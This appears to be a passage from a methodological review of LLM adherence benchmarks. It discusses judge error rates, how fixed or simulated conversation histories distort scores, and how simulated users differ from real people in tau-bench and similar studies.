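| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 87.9% | 98.4% |
| GPT-oss-120B (chosen) | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.1% | 98.6% |

They chose GPT-oss-120B because it was more efficient than GLM-4.7 and nearly as accurate.

With this judge, a model that never broke a rule would score about 88% with one constraint. With three constraints, it would need three correct verdicts for each reply. If the judge's errors are independent, its score would be

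0.883^3 ≈ 0.69

or about 69%. If the errors are not independent, the score could be anywhere from 65%, when no reply receives more than one wrong verdict, to 88%, when the errors always fall on the same replies. A score just below 60% with three constraints, which is where SEQUOR's best model ended, is therefore closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

These figures depend on the reference answers, and the researchers checked only some of those by hand. A model told to follow a constraint sometimes fails, and if the judge correctly rejects its answer, the validation counts this as an error. Suppose 5% of the supposedly compliant answers actually broke the rule, and the judge caught nearly all of them. The judge would then accept about 93% of the truly compliant answers, and a perfect model would score about 80% with three constraints.

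Some answers labelled compliant may actually break the rule. All four judges did worse on compliant answers than on violating ones, and it is easier to break a rule on purpose than to follow it. But the judges could also have done worse on compliant answers because they are too strict.

The 98.8% could also be too high because deliberate violations are probably more obvious than accidental ones, such as an answer that runs to 61 words.

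### Can judging errors create a decline?

Suppose the judge makes errors at the same rate in every round. If T is the true share of replies that satisfy a single constraint, then

measured accuracy = 0.883 × T + 0.007 × (1 − T)

The second term is the small share of violations that the judge accepts. (It gave no readable verdict on another 0.5%, which this formula treats as rejections.)

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
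|---|---|
| 100% | 88.3% |
| 90% | 79.5% |
| 60% | 53.3% |

A true fall of 30 points, from 90% to 60%, would appear as a fall of about 26. Constant errors therefore lower the whole curve and make it slightly flatter, but they can't turn a level curve into a declining one. By this reasoning, the average loss of 26.1 points in SEQUOR's Single regime corresponds to a true loss of about 30.

The Add regime is an exception, because the number of constraints rises during the conversation. Judging errors alone would lower a perfect model's measured accuracy from about 88% with one constraint to 69% with three, a drop of 19 points. With a new constraint every 10 rounds, models lost 65.4 points on average and the best model lost 40.0, so judging errors explain only part of the decline.

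The judge's error rate could also change over a conversation. The judge isn't given the round number, but late replies may be longer or only partly follow a rule, which would make them harder to judge. The validation can't rule this out because every reference answer was a reply to a single message. Having people mark a sample of replies from rounds 1 and 50 would show whether the error rate changes.

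### Replies that the tested model didn't write

In a test with a fixed transcript, even a perfect judge would be scoring a reply to a history the tested model might never have produced. MultiChallenge's histories, for example, came from older models and human editors, and the finished text was on average 74.5% similar to the original draft.

This matters most in the self-coherence category, where a model has to stay consistent with statements that another model made. That is a reasonable requirement, since a user sees only one assistant, but the score doesn't show how often the model would contradict its own statements.

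Earlier replies can help a model even when it didn't write them. *MT-Eval* (2024) had GPT-4 condense the conversation behind each of 240 follow-up questions into a single complete request, without the earlier replies. Every model tested did significantly better with the original conversation. The researchers found that models often built on the reasoning in earlier replies, which served as worked examples. The condensed requests may also have been less clear than the originals, although people reviewed them.

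Testing a model on a conversation history it didn't write can also distort its results. When Chen and colleagues swapped histories between models in TurnFlow, many failures became passes and vice versa. Li and colleagues found that replacing a model's own earlier replies with "Acknowledged" changed its results even when the replacement text was the same length. If good histories help weak models and bad histories make strong models perform worse, giving every model the same transcript could make them look more similar than they are in use.

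Giving every model the same conversation history is still better for comparing how they handle a particular situation, but letting each model build its own history gives a better estimate of what its users will experience.

### Mistakes by simulated users

If the model being tested generates its own earlier replies in the conversation, something else has to supply the user's turns. A script can't react to those replies. A simulated user can, but it sometimes plays the role incorrectly.

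Laban and colleagues manually reviewed several hundred of their sharded conversations. They found errors by the simulated user or another component in fewer than 5%, and errors that disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2%. Even if all of the latter turned a success into a failure, they would lower the average score by less than 2 points. The drop from Full to Sharded was about 27 points, so simulation errors can't explain it.

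Other simulators may be less reliable. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes simulated users that reveal information too early, invent facts or end the conversation too soon. The tested model may still receive a normal score, but for a different task than the evaluator intended.

The number of errors a simulated user makes can also depend on which model is being tested. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) paired the same simulator with assistants that had five different reply styles. The simulator carried out 62.8% of the workflows correctly when the assistant reported only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 92.8% when the assistant also repeated the details of the attempt.

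In one workflow, the simulated user was supposed to try up to five car models when booking a taxi. When the assistant gave only minimal reports, the simulated user stopped after three models and moved on to booking a restaurant. It reached the fourth model, and the booking succeeded, when the assistant repeated each choice, because it relied on the assistant's replies to keep track of the models it had tried.

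This is a more serious problem than a constant judging error because it can change the ranking of models. A model that writes fuller replies could score higher because the simulator makes fewer mistakes with them. The researchers designed these styles to be different, so the effect is probably smaller between real models. Style also mattered much less once the simulator kept its own record of what it had tried.

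### Simulated users compared with real people

The largest comparison here uses τ-bench, in which an AI agent handles customer service requests by looking up and changing records in a database. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 real people across 165 airline and retail tasks. They also ran the tasks with 31 user simulators and kept GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

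The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. These simulated customers were more cooperative than people and gave more information at the start. For example, 29.0% of the messages from people were short, compared with 1.0% of those from GPT-4o.

Simulators don't always make a task look easier. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o as the agent on 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six difficulty levels. It based the levels on how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user.

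| Success with simulated user | Success with people in the United States |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% |
| 60% | 39.0% |

The gap in the first row is partly due to how the researchers chose the tasks. A task that the agent fails five times out of five isn't necessarily impossible, and the agent would probably have passed some of these if the researchers had run the same simulator again. The second row is harder to explain this way, because the agent averaged 67.8% across all retail tasks with that simulator. We would therefore expect a repeat to raise the 60% figure slightly, if it changed at all.

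The choice of simulator also affected the success rate. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulating the user and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

A single simulated user can also hide differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real results was also larger for the second group (20.3 points versus 11.7).

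Chat simulators differ from people too. In the 1,000 real conversations Liu and colleagues used for comparison, people wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told to act as a generic user and 2,102 when given a detailed persona. Most of the simulated users also gave more praise and disclosed more about themselves than people did. In an adherence test, a talkative user might remind the model of an instruction by restating it, but the extra text could also make the instruction less prominent. The study didn't measure either effect.

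Comparisons in other settings also found differences. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) collected parallel conversations from people and simulated users under nearly identical conditions. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found that they fell well short of real users' range of behaviour.

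### Simulators trained on real messages

One response is to train the simulated user on what real users write. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flipping the Dialogue*, using WildChat conversations to create UserLM-8b. On coding and maths tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers concluded that more realistic users are harder to help.

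Later work makes that conclusion less certain. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, show an example in which UserLM-8b ends the conversation before stating all its requirements. An assistant can't meet requirements it never receives, so some of the 17-point drop may be due to the simulator. In the τ-bench study, success rates were also lower with four specialised simulators, including UserLM-8b, than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty with complex role-playing instructions, not to greater realism.

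Gul and colleagues trained a successor, UserLM-2.0, to sound natural while staying on task. They counted a conversation as valid if it ended properly, passed basic quality checks, and conveyed at least 80% of the requirements, and if at least one of three automatic detectors classified it as human. UserLM-2.0 met this standard 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol followed its instructions well but passed the naturalness test in only 10.2% of conversations.

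The improvement is large, but more than half of the new simulator's conversations still failed a fairly lenient test. A valid conversation can also omit up to a fifth of the requirements, and in an adherence test these could include the standing instruction.

*SimulatorArena* offers more encouraging evidence. It compared ratings from simulated conversations with ratings by 107 people who used nine models for maths tutoring or writing documents. With a basic simulator, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator received a profile of the user's knowledge, preferences or writing style. The simulated conversations cost less than 3% as much as those with people.

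The profiles came from the same conversations that the simulator was meant to reproduce, so the correlations could be lower for new users. A high correlation doesn't mean the scores are accurate either, because a simulator could raise every model's score by 15 points without changing their order. Simulators are therefore better evidence about which model is ahead than about how often a model will fail with real users.

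### Do better scores mean more satisfied users?

Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had succeeded, then compared their answers with τ-bench's own score, which is based mainly on the final state of the database. Participants said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those scored as passes. Ratings of efficiency and overall quality were almost the same for conversations that passed and those that failed.

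The benchmark may be right in some of these cases, because a participant can't see the database and might not realise that the agent booked the wrong flight. But the code can also reject an acceptable alternative, and other researchers have found errors in some of the tasks. The participants were playing a role, so a wrong booking had no real consequences for them.

An LLM judge wasn't a good substitute for asking people. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more human-like than the participants did, by about 55% of the scale's range, but judged task completion slightly more strictly.

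People also differ in how they rate the same model. *SimulatorArena* compared pairs of people who had used the same model to write about the same topic. Their conversation ratings differed in 78.5% of pairs, and by more than one point out of ten in 41.9%. An accurate benchmark score could therefore still predict an individual's satisfaction poorly.

τ-bench measures whether an agent completes a task, which isn't the same as following standing instructions. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues compared their judge with human verdicts, and Canaverde and colleagues compared theirs with labelled answers, but neither group tested whether higher scores led to more satisfied users. A direct test could have people set their own rules, count the violations and ask how much each one mattered.

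### What a report of a score should state

Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. For an adherence score, a useful report would state:

- who wrote the user's messages and the earlier replies, including the model and prompt behind any simulated user
- what the judge saw, and how often it rejected compliant replies and accepted violations in early and late rounds
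- how many constraints were active in each round, and whether they were all still in the model's input
- how often the simulated user made mistakes with each tested model
- whether the ranking stayed the same with another simulator and with real people
- the versions of the benchmark and judge, the tested model's settings, and the margin of error
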